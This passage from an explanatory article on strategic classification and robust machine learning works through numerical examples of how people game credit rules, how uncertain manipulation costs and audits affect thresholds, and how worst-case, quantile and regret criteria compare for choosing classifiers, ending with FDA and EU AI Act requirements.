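Without the subsidy, a threshold strict enough to keep out unqualified people in group A would also keep out many qualified people in group B, so the institution chooses a lenient one. With the subsidy, a strict threshold excludes fewer qualified people in group B, so the institution adopts one. Its error rate falls from 6.4% to 2.4%, but the threshold rises by more than the subsidy covers. Group B applicants pay more than before, and some qualified ones no longer get in. Hu and colleagues found similar results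 with linear costs and when the institution counts wrongful rejections twice as heavily as wrongful acceptances. In some cases, both groups and the institution would prefer that nobody could change their features.

These examples show that a subsidy can do harm, but the harm depends on the institution being free to tighten its rule. Hu and colleagues note that an institution can avoid it by offering the subsidy without changing how it classifies people. The effect also depends on which cost the subsidy lowers. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models subsidies that lower the cost of recourse, the legitimate steps a rejected person can take to qualify, but not the cost of manipulation. In this model, large enough subsidies narrow the difference between groups, and under some assumptions about costs they also benefit the institution.

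### What the model leaves out

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only gaming, in which a response changes the prediction but not the true outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement, which changes the true outcome for the better. A student who learns test-taking tricks is gaming an admissions test, while one who learns the subject is improving. If a strict rule leads people to improve, the burden on those who already deserved acceptance may be justified. The trade-off is therefore most convincing for features such as the number of open credit lines, which people can change without becoming more likely to repay.

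The model also measures the institution's interest by accuracy alone, but a bank may lose far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. If a default lost the bank three times what a repaid loan earned, the bank would want to accept only applicants with true likelihoods of at least 0.75. If raising a score cost applicants 4 per unit, the bank would have to set its threshold at 1 to keep out everyone below 0.75, and the social burden would be 1.333.

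Finally, Milli and colleagues derive the thresholds by assuming that everyone knows the rule and responds optimally. They doubt this assumption, citing self-published romance authors who learned to game Amazon's book recommendations by exchanging information in private chat groups. Where people learn gradually, Milli and colleagues suggest starting at the threshold that ignores gaming and moving towards the Stackelberg threshold over time. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves that, within a broad class of models of behaviour, assuming optimal responses leads to the rules with the highest social burden.

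## Setting a rule when people's responses are unknown

The bank in the last example could find its ideal threshold of 0.75 because it knew that raising one's apparent likelihood of repayment cost 4 per unit. A real bank would have to guess this cost. With a single score, a small mistake does little harm. If the true cost were 3.6, the 0.75 threshold would give an accuracy of 74.9% instead of 75%. If it were 2, accuracy would fall to 68.75%.

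Most rules combine several features, so the bank has to guess what each one costs to change. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) prove that a rule can be perfectly accurate under the assumed costs and no better than random guessing under slightly different ones.

### How far people can move a score

Suppose a bank computes a score as 3 × savings + 4 × credit lines, with both features in standardized units, and accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Changing savings by a and credit lines by b costs an applicant √(a² + b²), and a loan is worth 1 to them, so they would move a distance of at most 1. The most effective move of that size is 0.6 in savings and 0.8 in credit lines, which raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

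In general, if w_j is the weight of feature j and c_j is what it costs to change that feature by one unit, the largest change in score that a person can afford is

k = √( (w₁/c₁)² + (w₂/c₂)² + … )

A bank that knows k can add it to the threshold it would use if nobody responded. It then accepts exactly the people it would have accepted without gaming, so it loses no accuracy. The threshold of 0.75 in the last example recovered all the lost accuracy this way.

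If opening a credit line actually costs half what the bank thinks, k is √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5. A bank that added only 5 to its threshold will accept people whose true scores are up to about 3.5 points too low.

### A perfect rule for the wrong cost

The harm this does depends on how many people lie in that 3.5-point band. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld construct a population in which everyone is affected. Applicants who will repay all have a true score of exactly 1, and those who will default all have a true score of exactly −1. Within each group, savings and credit lines take every combination that gives that score, so only a rule that weights them 3 to 4 can separate the groups perfectly, and the bank can choose only the threshold.

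Under equal costs, people who will repay can raise their scores to 6 and people who will default can raise theirs to 4, so any threshold between 4 and 6 separates the groups perfectly. If credit lines are half as costly, the two groups can reach about 9.5 and 7.5, so the threshold has to lie between those numbers. No threshold separates the groups in both cases. A threshold of 5 gives everyone a loan when credit lines are half as costly, and a threshold of 8.5 gives nobody a loan when costs are equal. If half of the applicants will repay, the error rate is 50% either way.

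A much smaller mistake about costs can produce the same failure. If credit lines are 1% cheaper than the bank thinks, k is 5.03 instead of 5, and the failure occurs when the two groups have scores of 0.01 and −0.01.

The general theorem covers any two different costs of this kind, c₁ and c₂, and any share ε of positive cases up to one half. There is a population on which each cost has a rule that is perfect under it, but every rule that is perfect under c₁ has an error rate of ε under c₂, and every rule that is perfect under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − ε under c₁. Both the preprint and the published version misprint the last subscript as c₂, which would contradict the rule's being perfect under c₂. The proof makes clear that c₁ is meant.

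A cautious guess about how people will respond doesn't solve the problem. A bank might assume that every feature is easy to change and set a strict threshold. That keeps out people who would default, but it also rejects people who would repay and cannot change their features as much as the bank assumed.

Real populations are not arranged to defeat the bank, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study a more ordinary case in which the features of each group follow a bell curve. Let m be the distance from each group's average score to the midpoint between the groups, σ the standard deviation of scores within a group, and d the bank's mistake about k. With equal numbers in both groups, the mistake raises the error rate by

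Φ(m/σ) − ½·[ Φ((m − d)/σ) + Φ((m + d)/σ) ]

Suppose people who will repay average 0.6 on savings and 0.8 on credit lines, people who will default average −0.6 and −0.8, and each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. Then m is 5, σ is 2.5, and d is 3.5. The error rate rises from 2.3% to 14.0%, which is serious but far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The added error can grow with the number of features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld ran no experiments on data or people, but they plotted their formula for the added error for up to about a thousand features. When some features cost almost nothing to change, the added error approached 50 percentage points, even with every cost estimated to within one part in ten billion. People can then change their scores so much that a tiny relative error in estimating that change is enough to mix up the groups.

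### Guarding against a set of costs

Their remedy is to choose a set C of plausible costs and minimize the worst-case risk over it:

min over β of [ max over c in C of R^c(β) ]

Here β stands for the rule's weights and threshold, and R^c(β) is its risk after people with cost c have responded to it. Each cost leads to a different distribution of features, so this is distributionally robust optimization. The uncertainty set is

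U(β) = { D(β, c) : c in C }

where D(β, c) is the distribution that results when people with cost c respond to rule β. In Group DRO, the groups stay the same while the model changes. Here, every change to the rule also changes the distributions it has to guard against. If the bank gave credit lines no weight, for example, nobody would open them to get a loan, and their cost would no longer matter.

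The table applies this to the bell-curve example, where the bank knows only that a credit line costs between half its original estimate and the full estimate. Each figure is an error rate.

| Weights (savings, credit lines) and threshold | Equal costs | Credit lines half as costly |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), threshold 5 | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| (3, 4), threshold 8.54 | 14.0% | 2.3% |
| (3, 4), threshold 6.77 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
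| (3, 2), threshold 4.30 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

A threshold halfway between the two ideal ones limits the error to 5.1%. Halving the weight on credit lines reduces the error further, even though credit lines are the better predictor when nobody responds. Their uncertain cost then matters less, since k ranges only from 3.6 to 5. The resulting error rate is 3.9%, compared with 2.3% for a bank that knew the cost.

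For larger problems, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace 0-1 loss with a smoother loss that adds k to everyone's score. The cost affects this loss only through k, so the search for the worst cost in C becomes a search over a range of values of k. The loss is not convex, but adding a penalty on k makes it convex if the penalty is at least as strong as the share of positive cases. An ordinary penalty on large weights would have to be much stronger, because it ignores which features are easy to change. One of their two algorithms keeps a list of candidate costs and raises the weight of those with high losses, as Group DRO does with groups. Both algorithms converge at roughly the same rate as Group DRO.

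The guarantee holds only if the true cost lies in C. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture, but have not proved, that performance would decline gradually outside it. The choice of C therefore needs evidence. In *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023) use unlabelled data from earlier rounds to learn which changes people can make. An institution that has never deployed a rule has no such data, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld address cases like this, where even one bad round would be unacceptable.

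### People who do not respond optimally

Using a set of costs still means assuming that everyone responds optimally to the rule. If they did, they would change their features just enough to reach the threshold or not at all, so scores would pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point out that real scores often look different. American credit scores from 2003 show no such gap at 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, although this could also be because lenders use different cut-offs. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star.

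Until 2012, unusually many scores on New York's high school exit exams fell just above the cut-offs because teachers were altering them. This excess disappeared after the state reformed its grading. Students who have to earn a score apparently can't hit a threshold exactly the way people who control the score directly can.

A rule that assumes people respond optimally is too strict if they don't, which explains the extreme social burden in the theorem of Jagadeesan and colleagues from the last section. The theorem covers all models in which nobody puts more into changing their features than acceptance is worth to them, and nobody does worse when the threshold falls. Optimal responders game the rule whenever doing so is worthwhile, so the institution needs the largest safety margin against them.

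If half of the applicants in the single-score example never change their features, the bank's best threshold is 0.625, which gives an accuracy of 73.4% and a social burden of 0.326. If the bank wrongly assumes that everyone responds, it chooses a stricter threshold of 0.75, which lowers accuracy to 71.9% and raises the burden to 0.5625.

Stable thresholds are even more fragile. In the same example, every threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 was a Nash equilibrium. If even 1% of applicants never respond, none of these thresholds is an equilibrium. Some of the non-responders just below the threshold have true likelihoods above 0.5, so the bank would want to lower the threshold to accept them. If the threshold were below 0.625, the bank would want to raise it to keep out the people who moved up to it.

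Jagadeesan and colleagues model each person as responding to a version of the rule that contains small random errors, so some people stop short of the threshold and others go past it. The best rule for such a population has a lower social burden than the best rule for people who respond optimally, and in their simulations the burden fell as the errors grew.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested how well people respond to a rule they can see. They asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would score. Each participant saw a bar chart of the true feature weights and had 10 hours to divide among either two features (a résumé and a cover letter) or four. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and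 each hour after that by 1. The table shows how many people chose each kind of answer.

| Features and weights | Best answer | All hours on one feature | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Most participants found the best answer when the weights were similar, but only 6 of 48 did when they were unequal. On average, participants spent 2.1 hours too few on the most important feature when there were two features, and 4.1 hours too few when there were four. With four unequal features, 18 of 24 spent time on the least important one, where every hour was wasted. Real applicants might think harder, since participants were paid by the hour and the application was imaginary. But real applicants would rarely get such a clear explanation of the rule.

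Poor responses can help or hurt the institution. In the single-score example, if half of the people who would have moved up to the threshold stop short of it, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 68.75% to 71.9%, because most of them would have defaulted. At 0.75, it falls from 75% to 71.9%, because most would have repaid. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that poor responses can also help or hurt when rules use several features, and show that an institution can be worse off with biased people than with rational ones even if it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule.

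### Gaming in the field

Gaming can be expensive in real programmes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study by Camacho and Conover of a Colombian rule that decided who was poor enough for social programmes. After local officials learned how the rule worked, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Anecdotally, families hid their possessions and even borrowed children. In another study the paper cites, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

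These studies show that people respond, but they don't measure how hard each response is. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, much as digital lenders there do to set credit limits. They then paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, for example to make more calls in a week or receive fewer text messages. The less people changed a habit for a given payment, the harder it was to change.

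Outgoing calls and messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and text messages were easier to change than calls. Complicated features, such as how much a person's call lengths varied, were harder to change than simple ones, such as the average call length.

The researchers used these costs to train a rule that accounts for gaming. In their model, people respond to each feature's weight by changing the feature. If a feature has weight w, changing it costs (c/2)·(change)², and each point of score is worth 1, a person changes the feature by w/c, which raises the score by w²/c. If c were the same for everyone, the institution could subtract this amount. But c varies between people, so the score partly measures how easily someone can game it. Suppose w is 2, and c is 1 for some people and 4 for others. Their scores rise by 4 and 1, a difference of 3 points that is unrelated to what the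 institution wants to predict. With a weight of 1, the difference is only 0.75. Halving the weight halves the useful information the feature adds to the score but cuts this distortion by three-quarters, so the best rule gives less weight to features that are easy to change.

To test the rule, the team offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The team told only some participants how the app made its decisions. Disclosure lowered predictive performance by 23% on average for standard machine learning, but by only about 8% for the new method. With the new method, an institution legally required to explain its decisions could therefore do so with a modest loss of accuracy.

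The experiment is also somewhat reassuring about Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's theorem. The measured costs must have contained errors, yet the rule based on them still did better than one that ignored gaming. A worst-case population for those errors is possible but did not occur here. However, the app paid people according to predictions of traits such as income, so the experiment did not test a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. People also did not respond optimally. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that participants who saw the weights tended to change their habits in the right direction but varied widely, and that those who did not see them often changed in the wrong direction.

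A feature that is easy to game does not always need a lower weight. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that gaming can improve predictions if the people the institution wants to select find it easier than others do, because their effort is then evidence in their favour.

### Responses that are real improvements

All of these methods treat a response as noise to remove. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which every response is a real improvement. People who change their features become as likely to have a positive outcome as people who had those features from the start, so the responses cause pure covariate shift.

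The table compares the two cases for the single-score bank.

| Threshold | Accuracy if responses are gaming | Accuracy if responses are improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.75% | 71.9% |
| 0.625 | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 78.1% |
| 1 | 68.75% | 71.9% |

If responses are real improvements, the best threshold is still 0.75. The quarter of applicants who move up to it now repay 75% of the time, up from 62.5%, so part of the social burden produces something useful.

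An institution that can bring about real improvement may want a stricter rule than one concerned only with gaming. Shrivastava and colleagues state that, for a single feature, the best threshold under improvement always lies between the one that ignores responses and the one that guards against gaming, here 0.5 and 0.75. The lower limit is right, but the upper one does not hold for every population. Suppose nearly all applicants have a likelihood of about 0.6. Nearly all of them would move up to a threshold of 0.75, and the bank would be right about 75% of the time. They would also find it worth moving up to a threshold of 0.84, and the bank would then be right about 84% of the time.

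They also conclude that a rule designed to resist gaming is a better starting point than one that ignores responses, even when all responses are improvements. The bank's figures are consistent with this, at 78.1% for a threshold of 0.75 and 71.9% for a threshold of 0.5.

It is hard to know which case applies. Applicants' old records show that people with few debts tend to repay, but not whether someone who pays off debts to get a loan will be equally reliable. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's condition that the features cause the outcome is about what would happen if people changed, so the bank can check it only by observing people who do change. Sometimes people can improve the same feature in both ways, as with the admissions test in the last section, where tricks and real learning can lead to the same score.

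### Audits and penalties

Some institutions can check what people claim as well as set a rule, as lenders do when they verify income and tax authorities do when they audit returns. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the institution choose the rule and the audits together. For each feature that people can fake, it chooses the probability p of detecting a fake. It also chooses a penalty for those it catches. People know both before they act.

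In one example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant needs one more point to get a loan worth 1. Applicants can earn more income or fake it, and they can fake their assets, but they can only get the credential by earning it. Anyone caught faking loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1, so being caught costs 2. The table gives the cost of each way to gain the point, including the expected loss from being caught.

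| Way to gain one point | No audits | 5% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The applicant fakes the assets if the chance of detection is 5%, but earns the credential if it is 40%. The applicant and the rule are the same in both cases, so whether a rule leads to gaming or improvement depends partly on how well the institution checks.

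Faking a feature stops being worthwhile when

p × (loss if caught) ≥ (cost of the honest route) − (cost of faking)

If the honest route costs more than the loan is worth, the formula uses the value of the loan instead of the cost of the honest route. In the example, the lender needs a detection rate of (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 20% for assets and 15% for income. These rates depend on the rule. If the lender doubled the weight on assets, applicants would need to fake only half as much, the cost of faking would fall to 0.1, and the necessary detection rate would rise to 25%. A lender that gives more weight to a useful but easily faked feature therefore has to check it more often. Without audits, its only defence would be to give the feature less weight, which hurts honest applicants with substantial assets.

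More auditing is not always better, because inspections cost money and some lead to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, in their model, overall welfare is highest at the lowest level of auditing that deters gaming. If some people have less to lose than others when caught, the institution can do best by tolerating some gaming, because deterring everyone would take too many inspections.

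The model assumes that people weigh the probability of detection against the penalty correctly. Most participants in the college application study misjudged unequal weights on a bar chart, so real applicants may well misjudge audits too. The model also leaves a conflict of interest between the institution and a planner who counts the harm of false accusations. In the model, a 20% chance of losing 2 deters people as much as a 4% chance of losing 10, and the smaller chance requires fewer inspections, so an institution that does not bear that harm will prefer rare checks and severe penalties. The planner prefers frequent checks and mild penalties, because a false accusation then harms an honest person less. A legal limit on penalties would push the institution towards the planner's choice, because it would have to check more often to deter gaming.

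## Deciding whether a worst-case bound should govern the choice

Anyone who has to choose between classifiers can compare their average error on past cases or their worst-case error over a set of possible shifts. The two comparisons can favour different classifiers. Classifier A, the fracture detector, errs on 3% of X-rays from fixed machines and 40% of X-rays from portable ones. Suppose its developers also have Classifier B, which errs on 8% and 12%. If portable machines take a share m of a hospital's X-rays, the overall error rates are

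A: 3% + 37% × m

B: 8% + 4% × m

The rates are equal when m is 5/33, or about 15%. The last column of the table is for a hospital that uses A on fixed-machine X-rays and B on portable ones.

| Share of portable X-rays | A | B | A on fixed, B on portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| 5% | 4.85% | 8.2% | 3.45% |
| 15% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 14.1% | 9.2% | 5.7% |

The last column is the best at every share, so developers should first ask whether they have to choose. They must choose if nobody knows which group a case belongs to when the classifier runs, or if the law forbids separate rules for different groups, as it often does in lending.

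Suppose they do have to choose, and the share is normally 5% but could reach 30%. B's worst-case error is 9.2%, and A's is 14.1%. At a 30% share, B makes 490 fewer errors than A in every 10,000 X-rays, but at 5% it makes 335 more. B therefore makes fewer errors in the long run only if the higher share occurs more than 41% of the time.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. Patients who need a portable machine are often too ill to move, and a missed fracture may hurt them more. If 5% of 10,000 X-rays are portable, B makes 140 fewer errors than A on those and 475 more on the others. B is therefore the better choice even at 5% if an error on a portable X-ray does more than 3.4 times as much harm as another error.

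### Why an average may not be enough

Developers can often measure a classifier's error rate on each group without being able to predict how common each group will be. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies data that switch between a calm state and a crisis. The change in error equals the change in the share of crisis cases multiplied by the difference between the error rates in the two states, as in the formulas for A and B. On 25 years of global stock indices, a penalty based on this formula had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual changes in error when Poudel used the share of crisis periods that later occurred. Estimates from the training data alone had no significant correlation with those changes. Hospitals probably have an easier task than investors because they know which machines they plan to buy, but they can't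 foresee epidemics.

An average error over many sites may also not match the error at any of them. Suppose that a company sells one classifier to 100 hospitals, of which 90 have 5% portable X-rays and ten have 50%. A's error is 6.5% on average and B's is 8.4%, so the company would prefer A. But the ten hospitals would see an error of 21.5% with A and 10% with B. Good results at the other 90 hospitals don't help patients at these ten, and a wrong operation cannot be undone.

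Failures can also go unnoticed. According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), the adverse event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because this is not a reportable event. *AEGIS* cites a review of 943 reports on 823 medical devices that use AI, which found this system insufficient for judging whether the devices are safe. If nobody would notice an error rate of 21.5%, nobody would switch from A to B in time, so the protection has to be in place from the start.

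The case for a worst-case standard is clearest when people change their behavior in response to the classifier. Loan applicants look for combinations of features that a bank wrongly accepts, so a rare mistake can become a common way to get a loan. A hospital's decision to buy portable machines, by contrast, does not depend on how well A reads their images. Even in lending, the bank should guard only against changes that applicants would find worth making.

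### Who decides what is possible

How sensible a worst-case error is depends on the uncertainty set used to compute it. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. Doctors mostly test people who seem ill, so the order itself is evidence of disease. A developer worried about changes in testing policy might guard against every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of patients. In the example, the worst case is then a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

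Thams and colleagues instead let the developer specify which decision may change and by how much. Suppose doctors now test 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the odds of a test may rise or fall by at most a factor of three. Testing could then fall to 57% of sick patients or rise to 25% of healthy ones. A doctor can judge whether that is plausible, which is much harder for a KL divergence of 0.1. The method searches within these limits for the shift that raises the loss most, using an approximation because the exact search is hard.

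Choosing the limits of an uncertainty set takes judgement, but so does relying on average error, which amounts to choosing a set that contains only the training distribution. That set is rarely the most plausible one. A stronger objection to worst-case bounds is that a developer can pick the set after seeing the results, so that a favoured classifier wins. For example, A has the lower worst-case error with a limit of 12% on the share of portable X-rays, but B does with a limit of 30%. Developers should therefore fix the set before they compare classifiers.

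Even if the set of distributions is sensible, the worst one may not be worth preparing for, because its high loss may come from wrong labels. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method for corrupted data that trains for the best distribution in the set, whereas DRO trains for the worst.

### What protection costs

Any average accuracy lost to robust training is lost whether or not the shift occurs. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular datasets, and the table gives each method's scores averaged over them.

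| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, standard training | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees), standard training | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| DRO, chi-squared set | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| DRO, worst subpopulation above a chosen size | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| DRO, KL set | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Training with the chi-squared set, which like the KL set limits how much the frequencies of cases may change, improved worst-group performance by 3.1 points over the neural network but reduced mean performance by 2.1. Training with the KL set did worse than the neural network on both. XGBoost beat the neural network on both without robust training, so a better ordinary model is worth trying first. Results varied between datasets, and on one of them the KL set beat the neural network by 3.1 points on the mean and 9.6 on the worst group.

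Training for the worst case can be worthwhile when a shift does occur. In a regression task in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), KL-based DRO improved on standard training by 36.1% on shifted test sets, and Wasserstein-based DRO by 24.0%. The paper suggests that Wasserstein sets can include overly extreme distributions, which make training too cautious. Every test set in this comparison was shifted, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse these methods perform when there is no shift.

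The value of a worst-case bound also depends on what can be done when the classifier is in doubt. In a supply network that Li and colleagues study, robust methods lead to buying more stock in advance and spending less on emergency orders when demand rises. Sending a doubtful X-ray to a radiologist is similar to placing an emergency order. A hospital that can do this within minutes can choose A, the less robust classifier, with less risk than a clinic that has no radiologist.

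### How bad natural shifts are

Real shifts are often much milder than the worst one in a set. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) used data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, covering 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at the second site using all the data from the first but only participant characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the second. They then checked how often 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result.

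Intervals that assumed no shift contained the result too rarely. So did intervals that corrected only for differences between the participants, because something else had also changed between the laboratories. Worst-case intervals contained the result often enough but were far too wide, even though the researchers had used real data to set the size of the shift. The researchers' own intervals were reliable and much shorter. They assume that the relation between participants' characteristics and outcomes changes no more than the characteristics do, when both changes are measured in standardized units.

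This can be reconciled with Liu and colleagues' finding that most large losses on tabular data came from changes in P(Y | X). They looked only at pairs of places with large losses, while Jin and colleagues measured the size of every shift, and a modest change in P(Y | X) can still cause most of the loss.

Jin and colleagues limit their result to cases where differences arise by accident while everyone tries to do the same thing. It would not hold if one site deliberately recruited students and another recruited middle-aged people. It should not hold for applicants who study a lending rule either, because they all change in the direction the rule rewards. Jin and colleagues' data concern the average results of experiments, so it is an open question whether classifier errors follow the same pattern.

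### Bounding the error at most sites

A developer can aim for a point between the average and the worst case. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat sites as random draws from one population of sites. They look for the classifier with the lowest value of t such that

P( risk at a random site ≤ t ) ≥ α

The α-quantile of the loss across sites is the worst-case loss when α = 1 and the median site's loss when α = 0.5. The algorithm measures the loss at each training site, fits a smooth curve to these losses and minimizes the curve's α-quantile. The curve extends beyond the largest training loss, which allows for new sites that are worse than any in training.

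The method was tested on WILDS wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones. The table gives the loss on the new cameras. A lower loss is better.

| Training method | Average | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ERM) | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
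| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than standard training even on the worst camera. The quantile method also improved the average, which Eastwood and colleagues do not expect in general. They point out that 48 cameras is a small sample and may not be a random one.

On a second dataset, of molecules, the largest loss fell from 16.04 to 7.16 with α = 0.99, while the average loss rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053. The Group DRO results on that dataset are unusable because the paper prints the same quantiles for them as for the wildlife photographs.

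The quantile idea also works for evaluating a finished classifier. If developers measure its error at 29 randomly chosen hospitals not used in training, they can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all such hospitals have error rates no higher than the highest of the 29. The formula is the same as for the 59-case audit. Covering 99% of hospitals takes a sample of 299. The method requires a random sample of hospitals and enough labels at each, but no model of how hospitals differ. Eastwood and colleagues propose something similar for training, with data from 100 randomly selected US hospitals. They concede that real hospitals are not independent draws, since they share funders and suppliers, and that a new hospital may be unlike any in the sample.

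The value of α can determine whether A or B is chosen. For the company with 100 customers, A has the lower error at the 90th percentile (4.85%, against 8.2% for B), but B has the lower error at the 95th (10%, against 21.5% for A). Setting α at 90% therefore leaves out exactly the ten hospitals that A would harm. A quantile is better suited to differences that arise by chance than to cases where the same known sites will always be in the unprotected tenth.

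### Comparing with the best available classifier

Worst-case risk can also lead developers to focus on a site that is hard for every classifier. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes using regret instead, defined as a classifier's risk on a distribution minus the lowest risk that any available classifier has on it.

In their example, the task is to predict a number under squared error. At one site the number is always 0.1, and at the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

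| Prediction | Risk at first site | Risk at second site | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising worst-case risk selects 0.6, which is barely better than 0.3 at the unpredictable site and much worse at the other. Minimising regret selects 0.3. But Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case in which minimising regret leads to a bad choice. Classifier A has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 at two sites, and classifier B has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Because a third classifier is perfect at the first site and useless at the second, minimising regret selects A over B, although B is almost as good at the first site and far better at the second.

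If the share of portable X-rays can be anything from 0% to 30%, the worst regret is 4.9 points for A and 5.0 for B. A is therefore slightly better on regret, while B is better on worst-case risk. If the share cannot fall below 5%, B's worst regret drops to 3.35 points and B is better on both criteria. When a small change in the limits reverses a criterion's result, the decision should not rest on that criterion alone.

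Evidence about the share of portable X-rays matters more. At the ten hospitals on record, it ranged from 2% to 12%, and A has the lower error rate throughout that range. A similar hospital should choose A unless errors on portable X-rays are much more harmful than other errors. A hospital that is about to open a large intensive care unit has a specific reason to expect 30% and should choose B. Without such evidence, the worst case deserves more weight when errors are irreversible or hard to notice, and less when staff can catch them and change the classifier.

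### What a usable bound states

A figure such as "worst-case error 9.2%" is no use to a hospital that does not know what it covers. Suppose that B's developers tested it on the 2,000 old X-rays and found 152 errors among 1,900 from fixed machines and 12 among 100 from portable ones. A complete statement would contain:

- The set: hospitals where portable machines take at most 30% of X-rays.
- The assumptions: B's error rate on each type of X-ray is the same as at the old hospital, so its images and diagnoses must be comparable.
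- The data: the counts above, from a random sample of X-rays that the developers kept out of training.
- The confidence level: with 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 15.5%.
- The cost: compared with A, B makes 5 more errors per 100 fixed-machine X-rays and 28 fewer per 100 portable ones.

The limit of 15.5% comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each machine type with a 2.5% chance of failure. This gives limits of 25.6% for portable X-rays and 11.1% for the rest, which average to 15.5% when portable X-rays make up 30% of the total. Much of the gap between 9.2% and 15.5% comes from having only 100 portable X-rays. With 1,000 of them and the same error rate, the limit would be 12.7%.

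For a rule that people can respond to, the cost should include the social burden.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance, covers some of these items. It warns that good performance in some subgroups may mask poor performance in others, and recommends a plan for analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site, equipment and other factors. It also recommends justifying the sample size, describing the study's patients and equipment, and testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes" where the risk warrants it.

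Under this guidance, A's developers should report its 40% error on portable X-rays. A hospital that knows its own share of portable X-rays could then calculate A's error rate there, which is more useful than a worst-case figure for a set of shifts someone else chose. But the FDA expects statistical power for a subgroup only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, it expects a reasonable number of patients. In the section on testing, the FDA also doesn't ask manufacturers to define a set of shifts and bound the error over it.

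The EU's AI Act is binding but less specific. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* text, high-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. By itself, this article would let A's developers declare 95.15% accuracy without saying which mix of X-rays that figure assumes. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level of accuracy and robustness depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The Commission is also meant to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make the requirement more precise.

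These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit and employment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

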